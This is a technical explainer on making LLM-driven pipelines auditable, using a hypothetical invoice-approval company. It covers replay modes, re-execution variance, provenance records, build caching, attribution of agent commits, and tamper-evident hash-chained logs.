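*The Log is the Agent* introduced ActiveGraph, an open-source runtime for agents, in May 2026. ActiveGraph records events in an append-only log and computes the agent's current state by applying them in order, so the same log always gives the same state. Most agent software instead keeps its working state in memory or a database and writes a log alongside it. Each event in ActiveGraph's log has an identifier, a type, its content, a timestamp, the component that produced it, and a pointer to the event that caused it, if there was one.

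Behaviors are pieces of code that react to particular changes, sometimes by calling a model, and record what they do as new events. A behavior must not read the clock, generate random numbers or contact outside services except through the runtime. Nothing enforces this rule when a developer writes the code, so violations show up only during replay.

In permissive mode, the default for loading a run, ActiveGraph reapplies the recorded events and uses stored responses wherever a request's hash matches. Requests that no longer match go to the live model, and the answers become new events. In strict mode, it reruns the behaviors, compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. A behavior that reads the clock will pass in permissive mode and fail in strict mode, so reporting that a replay passed means little without stating the mode. Auditors should also check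 what goes into the hash, because the paper's list of hash inputs does not include temperature or other sampling settings, although the log records them.

The paper's main demonstration researches three companies for an investor. It generates questions, extracts claims from documents, looks for contradictions and risks, and writes a memo on each company. The run takes less than thirty seconds and produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. The logs from two runs were identical byte for byte.

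However, the demonstration comes with stored responses for all of those calls, so it never contacts a model and needs no API key. The matching logs show only that the surrounding code is deterministic given those responses. *The Log is the Agent* describes a passing strict replay as proof that a run is reproducible, which is true only in this narrower sense. If the invoice company passed the same test, its auditor could report that the code makes the same 10,000 decisions when it receives the recorded answers, but not that the model would give those answers again.

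ActiveGraph can also fork a run. A fork copies the events up to a chosen point and continues with its own log, perhaps with a different model or prompt. If someone changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps use stored responses and only the rest need new calls. The software then lists the differences between the two runs.

Every step after the branch runs live, so a difference may come from the change or from ordinary variation. *Repair or Resample?* measured this variation in 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems at temperature zero. Rerunning from the start reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point and then continuing live raised this to 81%. Nearly one in five failures did not recur even with the same earlier steps, so a single branch that avoids a failure is weak evidence that the change fixed it.

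ActiveGraph replays a log in full each time and cannot yet start from a saved midpoint. At the demonstration's rate of about 6.5 events per model call, a night of invoices would produce about 65,000 events and a year about 24 million. The company would do better to keep a separate log for each night.

### Workflow engines and partial playback

Workflow engines use playback mainly to recover from crashes. In Temporal, a widely used engine, workflow code must be deterministic, so developers put anything unpredictable into separate steps called activities. Model calls belong in activities, according to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK*. The engine stores each activity's result. After a crash, it reruns the workflow code from the start but uses the stored results instead of repeating completed activities.

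During a replay, Temporal checks the sequence of the code's commands against the recorded history. In its example of a faulty workflow, the code draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is at least 50. The first run draws 84 and waits. The replay draws 14 and skips the wait, so its next command doesn't match the history and the replay can't continue. Mistral AI says the same problem occurs in its own workflow engine when code reads the clock. Temporal also lets developers test their current code against a saved history, so a company already using it has a basic form of strict playback.

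This check can miss a changed prompt. If the activity itself fills in the template, editing the template doesn't alter the sequence of commands, and the replay doesn't rerun the activity. The replay therefore passes using the recorded answers to the old prompt. Reusing those answers is right for finishing an interrupted overnight run, but it doesn't show an auditor whether today's code would send the model the same prompt.

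In LangGraph, an agent framework from LangChain, "replay" reruns part of the workflow. LangChain's *Use time-travel* explains that steps before a chosen checkpoint keep their saved results, while later steps run live, including their model calls. An auditor who expects only saved results could unintentionally spend money and trigger real actions.

Chronicle lets developers choose which steps run live, so they can test a fix against a recorded failure. In one of its six test incidents, an invoice is sent in the wrong currency. The test supplies the model's recorded decision and runs the new invoicing code live to see whether an added currency check blocks the invoice. In all six incidents, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. Playing back every step could not distinguish the two versions, because it used the stored result instead of running the code that had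 been fixed. Chawla and Koul simulated the models and wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, so the result shows that the method works but not how many real faults it would catch.

| System | What it matches | What happens on a mismatch | Does it detect an edited prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveGraph, strict | Request hash, then every event in order | Stops | Yes |
| ActiveGraph, permissive | Request hash | Calls the live model | Yes, but continues |
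| Bernstein | Model, prompt, provider, temperature and token limit | Stops, unless the operator allows live calls | Yes |
| VCR.py, default matching | Request method and web address | Raises an error in "once" mode if a recording exists | No |
| Temporal | Sequence of commands | Cannot continue until someone fixes the code | Not if the activity builds the prompt |
| Chronicle | Step name and count | Raises an error | Not from the count |

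### One changed word

Suppose an employee changes "Check this invoice" to "Verify this invoice" in the template on December 2. Every request contains that sentence, so every key changes. Playback of the December 1 run matched all 10,000 requests the day before the edit. With the new template, none would match, and a strict run would stop at the first request.

A permissive run would finish, but it would be a new run. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. At about 3,000 input and 250 output tokens per invoice, the night would cost roughly $170, not counting reasoning tokens or any discount for cached prompts. Some verdicts would probably change. If the report contained only "replay completed", a reader could easily think the company had reproduced the December 1 run.

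The misses are correct because the stored answers were given to the old wording, so the company should not remove the template from the key to avoid them. To reproduce the December 1 run, it should run playback with that night's code and template, which it can find from the commit identifier and template hash in the record. To learn whether "Verify" changes any verdicts, it has to call the model.

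Playback software should have a mode that counts all misses without calling the model, because the number of misses can help identify their cause. If all 10,000 requests miss, the cause is probably something they share, such as the template or a setting. Forty misses from one supplier suggest that somebody edited that supplier's record.

To compare the old and new runs, NovaFabric first pairs calls that have the same parent step, if that step is unique. It then finds identical requests and pairs the calls between them by position. An edited prompt therefore appears as one changed call rather than a deletion plus an addition. The invoice company can pair calls by invoice number instead.

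### What to compare in a re-execution

An auditor can resend the exact recorded request and compare the new output with the recorded one by tokens, by parsed decision or, for an agent, by sequence of tool calls.

Comparing tokens makes sense mainly for a company that runs its own model. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September paper on NovaFabric describes an "exact" mode that re-executes a run with the same weights, software container, data and environment. In the October release, this mode only reports whether a run qualifies for re-execution. Even on the company's own server, leftover cached text can change the result. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared repeated runs in ten configurations and found that 8.8% to 77.5% of episodes diverged. In one configuration, after the researchers disabled one layer of caching, 79 of 80 episodes agreed. The exception was the first episode, which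 started with an empty cache in one run but not in the other. A company should therefore restart the server before each re-execution.

For invoices processed by a hosted model, an auditor should compare the parsed verdicts. For agents, Khatchadourian separates the set of tools called, their order, the arguments and the results. In each of 50 compliance cases, Claude Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools in every run, but it kept the same order in only 22. Reversing two lookups is often harmless, but if a sanctions check appears in one run and is missing from the next, an auditor should find out why.

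High agreement can be misleading. A text-only model in the same experiments scored 100% for repeating its tool sequence because it never called a tool. Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), points out that an agent may also repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact every time.

### How many times to repeat the call

The company can estimate how often verdicts change across a night's run by resending each of the 10,000 requests once. To check a single disputed invoice, the auditor has to resend its request many times. If n independent calls all return "approve", the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the probability of any other answer is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

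| Calls, all returning "approve" | Upper limit on the probability of another answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At the prices above, 59 calls cost about a dollar before reasoning tokens, so there is little reason to make only three. The auditor should fix the number in advance so that she can't keep making calls until a "hold" turns up. She also has to make the calls while the provider still serves that model version.

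When the answers are mixed, she should report a range. If 14 of 20 calls return "hold", the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from 48% to 85%, so she can't yet be confident that "hold" is the more common answer. *Causal Agent Replay* takes a similar approach to hosted models, reporting how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones instead of claiming that a run is reproducible.

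### Keeping payments out of a rerun

If a rerun of invoice 48213 continued past the parser with working bank credentials, it could pay the supplier another €4,180. The simplest way to prevent this is to stop the rerun at the verdict, since the comparison doesn't require any later steps. If the test has to include the payment code, the company should connect that code to a test version of the bank's service, on a machine with no real credentials and no network route to the bank.

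Replay software provides only part of this protection. NovaFabric classifies each tool by what it can change and requires the operator's separate permission for lookups, writes, effects on outside systems and tools of unknown type. But it reports network connections during replay without blocking them. Chawla and Koul note that their recordings hold a tool's input and output but not the changes it made elsewhere, and they recommend using a sandbox (an isolated test environment) for any destructive tool that runs live.

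The supplier table will have changed since December 1, so the rerun should look up suppliers in the copy from 01:58 that night. The agent may also look up something it didn't look up in the original run, and the record will have no result for it. The software should then stop and report the missing result, because the model might conclude from an empty result that the supplier doesn't exist.

### What an outside auditor can rerun

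An outside auditor can play back a run on her own machine with the log and the code. To re-execute it, she needs an account with the provider, and for agents that run on some Claude models she may need the company's own account.

In a multi-turn conversation, each new request repeats the earlier turns, including the encrypted blocks that hold Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the model can use a block only if everything before it is unchanged, including the instructions, tool definitions and messages, and only certain models can read another model's blocks. Blocks from Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one.

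If an earlier turn has been edited, Fable 5.2 by default rejects the request with an error. Replaying the run from an unrelated account causes no error, so the auditor should always send the optional header that makes the response list dropped blocks. If a block is listed with the reason `organization_binding_mismatch`, the model did not receive the original input, so a different answer is not evidence that the model is inconsistent.

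Redaction causes a similar problem. A company may want to remove names and bank details from a conversation before giving it to an auditor, but that changes the earlier turns. Anthropic advises customers who remove such data to remove every later reasoning block too. The auditor then has to rerun the conversation without that reasoning, even from the right account.

According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Fable 5.2 checks for edits on every account, but Fable 5.1 returns the error by default only on accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. An auditor who replays an edited conversation on Fable 5.1 from a new account may therefore get an error that wouldn't occur on the company's older account.

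The account is the company's organization if it buys Claude through Anthropic's own API, or its AWS account if it buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock. A company that switches between the two may be unable to rerun its old Fable 5.2 conversations with their reasoning.

Anthropic recommends replaying stored conversations through the account that produced them. In practice, the auditor should take the requests from a log she has checked, send them through the company's account herself and save the traffic as it arrives. The company still controls the account, so this is less independent than rebuilding a program on her own machine, but it is much better than accepting a rerun the company did alone.

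Opus 5.5 is not on the list of models with account-bound reasoning, so an auditor can normally replay its runs from her own account. The API may still omit the reasoning blocks if the account that produced them is no longer in good standing, which could well happen to a company under investigation for fraud.

The invoice pipeline avoids these restrictions because it sends one request per invoice, with no earlier turns and no reasoning blocks to return. An auditor can send the recorded request for invoice 48213 from any account with access to Opus 5.5, and the model will receive everything the company sent on December 1.

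## Storing model outputs with a record of their origin

A company can call the model once, have someone review the answer, and store it as a fixed input for every later run. The steps that follow are then reproducible in the traditional sense, and an auditor can rerun them without an account with the provider. But a stored answer can go out of date, and the company also has to record which model and prompt produced it, because the file alone doesn't show this.

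### When to call the model again

For generated code, storing the output is almost always better than calling the model in every build. Suppose the invoice company asks a model to write a small parser for supplier 771's unusual invoices. If the nightly build called the model each time, it would deploy a program nobody had read, and two builds of the same source could behave differently. If the company stores the file, a reviewer reads the program once, and the tests run on the exact bytes that go live. When the supplier changes its layout, somebody generates a new version and reviews the differences like any other code change.

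The verdict on an invoice is a data label. Each new invoice needs its own model call, but the company should store the resulting label and reuse it when a later step needs it. If the month-end report called the model again instead of reading the stored verdicts, some answers would differ, and the report would show "hold" for some invoices that the company had already paid. Nobody can review 10,000 labels a night, so each stored label also needs a field showing whether a person checked it.

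If a model reads the test results and decides whether new payment code may go live, its approval applies only to that version of the code. The company should fix the number of calls for each version in advance and store the answer with the version's content hash. Otherwise an engineer can rerun a failed job until it passes. If the model approves a faulty release 10% of the time, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one approval.

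The record should also include the decisions people made about the model's output. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers stored with the technical data, including their reasons and scope. They also want the record to show what the evaluations covered and which limitations people knew about at sign-off. If a manager let the release through despite a failed test, that waiver should be stored with the model's verdict.

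### How build tools hold a stored output

The simplest method is to commit the output to the source repository, so that every build from the same commit reads the same bytes. A repository is poorly suited to storing 10,000 labels a night, so the company can store those elsewhere and commit a lock file that lists each file's name, location and content hash. The build downloads the files and stops if a hash doesn't match.

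Both methods fail if a script can still call the model. For convenience, scripts often include a line that regenerates the file when it is missing. On a new machine, that line would create a different parser, and the finished program would no longer match the commit. A lock file catches this only if the hash check runs after the script.

Nix, a package manager and build tool, normally blocks network access during build steps but allows it in fixed-output steps. For these, the developer declares the hash of the output in advance, and Nix fails the step if the result has a different hash. Nix's *Content-addressing derivation outputs* describes the purpose as "carefully controlled impurity". Later steps receive only the expected bytes, whatever the fixed-output step does on the network.

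Nix's developers designed this hash check for downloads, where the hash is usually known beforehand. A pipeline developer learns the hash of a model's output only after the call. She can declare a placeholder hash, let the step fail, review the output and then declare its real hash. Nix keeps outputs that fail the check, so the second attempt doesn't need another call.

According to Nix's *Advanced Attributes*, Nix computes a fixed output's storage path from only its name and declared hash. If somebody edits the prompt without changing the hash, Nix reuses the old answer. That makes sense when only a download's address has changed, but a changed prompt usually needs a new answer. If a cleanup deletes the stored copy, Nix has to call the model again, and the step fails unless the new answer is identical. The company therefore needs a backup, because nobody may be able to generate those bytes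 again once the provider retires the model.

Bazel, a build tool that Google developed, splits a build into actions with declared inputs. It avoids repeating work by hashing each action's inputs, output names, command and environment variables. The action cache maps that hash to a description of the result, and a second store holds the output files under their own content hashes.

If an action calls a model, Bazel caches the answer and every machine that shares the cache reuses it, even though nobody has reviewed it or decided to keep it. The cache may delete old entries to save space. The next build then calls the model again and uses whatever answer it returns. An auditor also can't use the cache as an archive, because its files don't show which build they belong to.

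The provider's model is not one of the declared inputs, so if an alias moves to a new version, the action's hash stays the same and Bazel returns the old model's answer. Compilers installed outside the project cause a similar known problem in Bazel, where two users with different compilers can wrongly share results. Bazel's sandboxing guide warns that a bad entry in a shared cache affects every developer on the project. jmmv.dev (2025) covers ways to poison the cache by accident or on purpose. The company should let only its central build server write to a shared cache.

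Bazel also allows network access by default. According to VirtusLab's *3.2.6 Hermeticity Settings*, an action can silently fetch data from a remote service, and the build will succeed until that service becomes unavailable. Setting `--sandbox_default_allow_network=false` blocks network access, except for steps tagged `requires-network`. An auditor can search for that tag to find the steps that could reach a model. The block doesn't cover actions that run outside the sandbox, including those on Windows, so the company should also keep its model API key off machines that don't need to call the model.

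| Where the output is | Somebody edits the prompt | The provider changes the model | The stored copy disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed file | The build uses the old answer | The build uses the old answer | Git history still has it |
| Lock file and separate storage | The build uses the old answer | The build uses the old answer | The build stops |
| Nix fixed-output step | The build uses the old answer until somebody changes the hash | The build uses the old answer | Nix makes a new call and fails unless the answer is identical |
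| Bazel cache | Bazel makes a new call if the prompt is a declared input | The build uses the old answer | Bazel makes a new call and accepts any answer |

### When a stored output is stale

An output is stale if the company would no longer send the request that produced it. Each build can check for this without calling the model by assembling the current request, hashing it and comparing the result with the hash stored beside the output. If the hashes differ, the build should stop and report that the output must be regenerated and reviewed again. This check catches edits to the template, the source documents, the settings and the model identifier.

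Checking whether the request has changed won't detect a provider pointing an alias to a different model, but this hardly matters for generated code. A parser that passed review in November still works in December, even if the model that wrote it has changed. Some labels do go stale while the request stays the same. For example, a supplier's creditworthiness can change even if its record doesn't, so a stored judgment about it needs an expiry date.

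### Provenance statements

A build system can attach a signed statement to a file, recording how it produced the file. The in-toto framework for securing software supply chains defines the outer structure for a statement about one or more files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines the contents of a statement about a build. The SLSA specification recommends its own format but doesn't require it.

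Say the company's build server runs a job that sends the request for the supplier 771 parser and saves the answer. With SLSA's fields, the statement could look like this.

| Field | Meaning | Value for the parser |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The files that came out | parse_771.py, with its SHA-256 hash |
| buildType | The kind of job, which determines how to read the parameters | A type that the company defines for "one model call that writes one file" |
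| externalParameters | Choices that a user of the build server can make | Model identifier, effort, token limit, location of the template |
| resolvedDependencies | What the job read | Content hashes of the template, the sample invoices and the finished request |
| builder.id | The platform that ran the job | The company's build server |
| metadata | The particular run | Run identifier, start and finish times |
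| byproducts | Other files worth keeping for an investigation | The raw response, including the model name that the provider returned |

To check the file, an auditor would work through the statement as follows.

1. She hashes parse_771.py and compares the result with the subject.
2. She verifies the signature and checks that the signer may sign for this builder. In SLSA's example, GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build.
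3. She compares the external parameters with the company's rules, such as its list of permitted models. SLSA treats these values as untrusted, so she can't skip this step.
4. She follows the hashes of the dependencies to the template and the sample invoices.

The prompt hash goes under the dependencies because SLSA's guidance is to put hashes there and only the values themselves in the parameters. The weights of an open model can go there too, with a content hash. The company has no weights to hash for a hosted closed model, so the statement can include only the model's name.

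SLSA 1.2, the current version, defines no fields for prompts, models, sampling settings or refusals. A company that wants to describe a model call has to define its own build type or add extension fields. Defining a build type is safer because the company can then record the model as an external parameter. Under SLSA, verifiers should reject unexpected external parameters but ignore extension fields they don't recognize, so they are more likely to catch a forbidden model if it is listed in the parameters. With either method, another company may use different names, and a general-purpose verifier won't be able to interpret a prompt hash.

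SLSA treats missing, null and empty fields as the same, so once a call record is copied into this format, an empty list of tools no longer shows that the model had no tools. The company should write "none" instead. SLSA also requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, even at Build Level 3, so a statement can meet that level and still omit a document that the model read.

The signature shows that the statement came from the company's build server and hasn't been changed since, but not that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the parser. Unless the provider signs its responses, an auditor has to trust the server's record of which model wrote the parser.

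If a reviewer corrects even one line of the parser, its hash changes and the statement no longer matches the file. The company should commit the model's output unedited and put the corrections in a second commit, so that anyone can see what the model wrote and what the reviewer changed. When the ordinary build later packages the parser, it produces its own statement, which lists that commit as a dependency. VirtusLab's *6.7.6 Build Provenance and Attestations* cautions that no single part of a Bazel setup can supply the whole statement. The build graph, the run's results, the file store and the build server each hold some of it, so somebody has to write code to combine the pieces.

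### What component lists add

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product. Of the two main formats, CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since version 1.5, and SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI models and datasets. An entry for a model can include its name, version, supplier, license and training details.

These lists are most useful when a provider announces that a model is faulty or will be retired, because the company can search them for every product that uses the model, including products it bought from other firms. But the lists describe products, not individual runs. The list for the invoice pipeline might name Claude Opus 5.5, but it wouldn't show whether that model or a fallback judged invoice 48213. A list that names only an alias is of little use, since the alias may have pointed to several models during the product's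 life.

### Marking commits that a model wrote

Git records an author for each commit but has no standard field for recording that a model wrote the change. Agents that mark their work usually add themselves as a co-author in a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message. Less often, the agent appears as the author, and some add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists these forms and notes that some agents don't mark their commits.

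Some open-source projects now require contributors to disclose AI use. One example in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) is picoclaw, which asks contributors to label their work as fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. It is unclear how many contributors follow such rules.

The marks that credit an AI tool in a commit also depend on the tool's settings. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code users can replace the attribution with any text and that Cursor users can turn it off. Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. A fall in marked commits could therefore be due only to a changed default.

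Commit records can fail to show that a model wrote the code. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large mathematical proof in the Lean language, for which language models produced all the code and all 2,778 commits. Only 788 commits (28.4%) carried an agent's name. In the early months, the agents ran in developers' own terminals and used the Git identity already set up there, so Git credited the developers even though nobody had tried to hide the agents' role.

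Agents' commits are hard to detect afterwards if they weren't marked. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the marks, and tested whether software could tell agents' commits from people's. On the full test set, the best detector ranked a random agent commit above a random human one 86% of the time (AUC 0.859). But only 5.9% of the test commits came from agents, and at the threshold chosen for use, two of every three commits the detector flagged were human. On a smaller sample, GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as the trained detectors without special training for the task.

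For example, if a repository has 10,000 commits, about 590 of them by agents, an auditor who reviews the 100 most suspicious commits can expect to find 32 of the 590.

Most of the evidence that an agent wrote a commit comes from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10, so a developer could remove much of the evidence by shortening the message. Detectors also did poorly on agents missing from their training data. For Claude Code, one detector's AUC fell to 0.524, barely better than guessing.

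*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much better result on a different problem. Its classifier identified which of five known agents had submitted each of 33,580 pull requests, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 97.2%. It did not have to tell agents from people, and a pull request contains more text to work with than a single commit.

An organization that needs this information has to record it at commit time. Horikawa and colleagues suggest having the build server reject commits without a disclosure, and storing the attribution in signed metadata that survives when developers merge several commits into one. The invoice company should also add the hash of the model request, which leads to the exact prompt and model version, because "Co-Authored-By: Claude" identifies only a product.

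### Tracking data with W3C PROV and lineage tools

SLSA suits a job that produces a few files. In a data pipeline, the company needs to connect thousands of records, and people may ask about any one of them. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard describes these connections with three basic types. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or creates entities, and an agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity. An agent in this sense need not involve AI. M. Okafor, who approved the template, and the service account ap-nightly are both agents.

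The model call for invoice 48213 is an activity with a "used" link to the request and a "wasAssociatedWith" link to ap-nightly. The response has a "wasGeneratedBy" link to the call. An investigator can follow these links backwards from a result to its sources, or forwards from a faulty source to everything else it affected.

Engineers call the path of data through such steps its lineage. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes lineage, how data changed over its life, from provenance, where it came from, though many people treat the terms as synonyms. OpenLineage, an open standard for lineage, defines events that identify a job, a specific run of that job, and the datasets it read and wrote. MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning work, groups the settings, measurements and files from each run and can also record traces of model calls.

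Lineage between datasets is too coarse to investigate a disputed payment. It would show only that the night's verdict table came from the night's invoices and the supplier table, which is true of all 10,000 verdicts. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) likewise distinguishes tools that track whole files from its own method, which tracks individual records. The invoice company can easily get record-level links by storing the call identifier in the same row as each verdict. ActiveGraph is similar. In the demonstration in *The Log is the Agent*, each claim in a report is linked to the code and model request that produced it and to the document it came from.

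For a pipeline that searches a document collection before calling the model, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the retrieved passages, their similarity scores, and the access filter that applied. The filter can explain why the model never received an important document that was in the collection.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to AI agents. It treats each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a model and generates a response, and it links that call to the tool that relied on the response. A developer marks each tool with one line of code and wraps the model client, and the software records the rest.

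They tested the format on a workflow modeled on metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a language model chooses the control settings for each layer. Each choice influences the next, so an early mistake can spread through the whole part. They ran five example queries, such as finding the prompt behind a surprising decision and tracing a faulty decision forward to later layers. The examples show that the format can express these questions, but the test did not measure how often the records give a complete or correct answer.

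*Workflow Cards* (2026) tested whether language models can use such records. The models did better with a prepared summary of a run than when they had to query the raw provenance data. But the test with real provenance covered only one workflow and used one human rater, and the same models wrote and scored the answers. Larger comparisons are scarce. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from source to outcome, so a company choosing a tool must rely mostly on its own trial.

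### From a payment back to its prompt

With these links in place, an investigator can trace the €4,180 payment for invoice 48213 in a few steps.

1. The bank statement lists payment P-90877. The company's payment table links that number to the step check-invoice-48213 in the run of December 1.
2. The verdict table has "approve" for that step, and links it to response 27be… and to commit 4be1d07, the code that extracted the verdict.
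3. The response came from the second attempt at the call, and the provider returned the model name claude-opus-5-5.
4. The call used request 9f31…, which the code built from template c07a…, invoice 48213 and the copy of supplier record 771 from 01:58.
5. M. Okafor had accepted the template on November 17 and the €5,000 limit for automatic payments on November 3.

She can test the fourth link the same way playback does, by running commit 4be1d07 on the saved template, invoice and supplier record and hashing the result. If the hash is 9f31…, those documents produce the recorded request. Otherwise, one of the saved copies is wrong or the request contained something that nobody recorded.

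If an auditor discovers that somebody tampered with supplier record 771, she can search for every call that used the same copy and find the other payments to check. This works only if the company never overwrites a record. If an employee later changes the verdict from "approve" to "hold", the company should add a new row with the employee's name, because overwriting "approve" would leave a payment with no verdict to explain it.

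### What a provenance record leaves open

The trail records everything the model received for invoice 48213, but not what made it answer "approve". The 9 KB of instructions, the amount and the supplier's bank details are all linked to the call in the same way. Wang and colleagues also distinguish influence from support. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, as when a false record causes an action.

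One way to record an output's origin is to ask the model which sentences it relied on. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* tested this approach by giving the model only the sentences it had named and asking the question again. GPT-4o reached the same answer 74% of the time, GPT-4o mini 65% and Gemini 2 Flash 53%. Current models may do better, and an auditor can run the same check on them.

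The paper's own tool, BLIP, finds a set of sentences that reproduces the answer, in which removing any one sentence would change the answer. Journalists working with police records wanted something like this because they were checking extracted names against documents dozens of pages long. Removing sentences one at a time took over two hours on documents of about 9,000 tokens and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. BLIP's cost is comparable to the original question's.

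This could work well for invoices the model marks "hold". The tool might return just the old and new bank account numbers, which an auditor can check in seconds. An "approve" is harder to explain because it depends on finding nothing wrong anywhere in the invoice. Removing the line about the changed account may make the model more likely to approve, so a short extract that also gets "approve" explains very little. Even a good extract shows only what was enough to produce the answer. To find out which line made the difference, an auditor has to test altered requests.

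## Keeping logs intact, private and long enough

The invoice company runs both the pipeline and the log, so anyone with administrator rights could change an awkward entry before an auditor reads it. The company can make such changes detectable with little effort. It is harder to keep the log long enough for a late dispute without keeping personal data longer than the law allows.

### Hash chains

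In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

h_i = SHA-256(r_i ‖ h_{i−1}).

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data of any length into a 32-byte hash. According to its documentation, *halo-record*, an open-source recorder for AI agents, puts each record into a standard JSON format before hashing it, so that the order of the fields doesn't affect the hash. The first record uses 64 zeros in place of a previous record's hash.

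Suppose the model answers "hold" on invoice 48290, but a clerk pays it anyway and later changes the logged verdict to "approve". An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash will get a different value from the stored one. If the clerk replaces the stored hash too, that entry passes, but the next entry fails because it still contains the old hash. To hide the change, the clerk has to recompute the hash of every later entry.

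The verifier that Ojewale and colleagues built replays the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. The company can then tell where the log stops being trustworthy, but it needs a separate copy to see what the entry contained before the edit.

A chain needs a fixed order, so a pipeline that checks twenty invoices at once has to send all its entries through a single writer or keep a chain for each worker. If the company starts a new chain every night, the first entry should include the last hash from the previous night's chain. Otherwise someone could delete a whole night's entries without breaking any chain.

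### Why someone else has to hold the latest hash

Recomputing 10,000 hashes takes about a second and requires no secret key. A clerk who can write to the whole log could therefore rebuild the chain after the edit, and every check would pass. The last hash would change, because it depends on all the earlier entries. Removing entries from the end is even easier, since the shorter chain is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this works only if the auditor knows from another source where the log should end.

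The company therefore has to give the latest hash to a witness, someone it doesn't control. In Halo-record, the witness receives only the number of records and the latest hash, so it never sees the invoices. Suppose the company sends the count and hash to its outside accountants at 06:00 each day. If someone later deletes one of the 10,000 entries and rebuilds the chain, neither the count nor the last hash will match the accountants' copy.

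The auditor must have reason to trust the witness. Zorz (2026) points out in *Halo-record* that a witness the company runs itself proves nothing to a customer.

The pipeline paid invoice 48213 at 02:14, and the accountants received a hash covering its log entry almost four hours later. The company could have rewritten the entry during that time. Sending a hash every ten minutes would cut that period to ten minutes at most.

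### Hash trees

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, an auditor needs all the entries after it. For an invoice halfway through the night's log, that means about 5,000 records about other suppliers. A hash tree (or Merkle tree) avoids this.

With four records, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair hashes together to get a single root. To prove that C is in the tree, the company gives the auditor C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Without reading A, B or D, the auditor hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and compares the final value with the root that the witness holds.

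Each level roughly halves the number of hashes, so 10,000 records need 14 levels (2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384). The proof for one invoice contains at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. If the log covers a year's 3.65 million invoices, the proof contains at most 22 hashes. A supplier could use this proof to check its own invoice's entry without learning anything about its competitors.

A second kind of proof shows that yesterday's tree is the beginning of today's, meaning the company has only added records since. One proposal at the IETF, the body that standardizes internet protocols, relies on this kind of proof. A registry, which the proposal explicitly treats as untrusted, signs the root of its tree at intervals. Independent witnesses check that each new root is consistent with the last, countersign it, and publish their signatures where the registry can't change them.

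### False and missing records

Neither structure verifies that a record was true when the software wrote it. If the software logs a parser's default as the model's answer, the chain will preserve the error. A dishonest administrator could also change the recorder's code to write false entries from the start.

A chain or tree also cannot reveal a call that nobody logged. If an employee sends an invoice to the model from a laptop and pays it by hand, the log has no gap because the call was never entered. An auditor can find such cases only by comparing the log with outside records, such as the bank statement and the provider's bill.

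The main ways of protecting a log differ in what they leave the company able to do.

| Protection | What it adds | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain in the company's own storage | Reveals edits by anyone who doesn't rebuild the chain | Edit an entry and rebuild the chain |
| Write-once storage | Blocks changes and deletions until a set date | Change entries before they reach the storage |
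| Signed entries | Show which server or person wrote each entry, if the keys are safe | Sign altered entries with its own keys |
| Outside witness | Reveals changes made after the witness received a hash | Change entries before sending the hash |
| Public transparency log | Does the same, and lets everyone compare the same published hash | Change entries before publishing the hash |

Write-once storage is the only one of these methods that prevents damage. A witness can prove that 300 entries are missing but can't restore them. Some databases and cloud storage services can lock data until its retention period ends. The auditor should check who controls the lock, because some settings let an administrator remove it.

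Signatures are most useful when several departments or companies write to one log. They prevent a hacker who can edit the log but doesn't have the signing key from changing entries undetected, though the company can still do so because it has the key.

A public transparency log is an append-only list that anyone can inspect. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. Publishing hashes there prevents a company from showing the auditor one version of its own log and the tax office another, each with a valid chain. The company should publish only one hash a night and keep hashes of individual records out of the public log, because nobody can withdraw an entry later.

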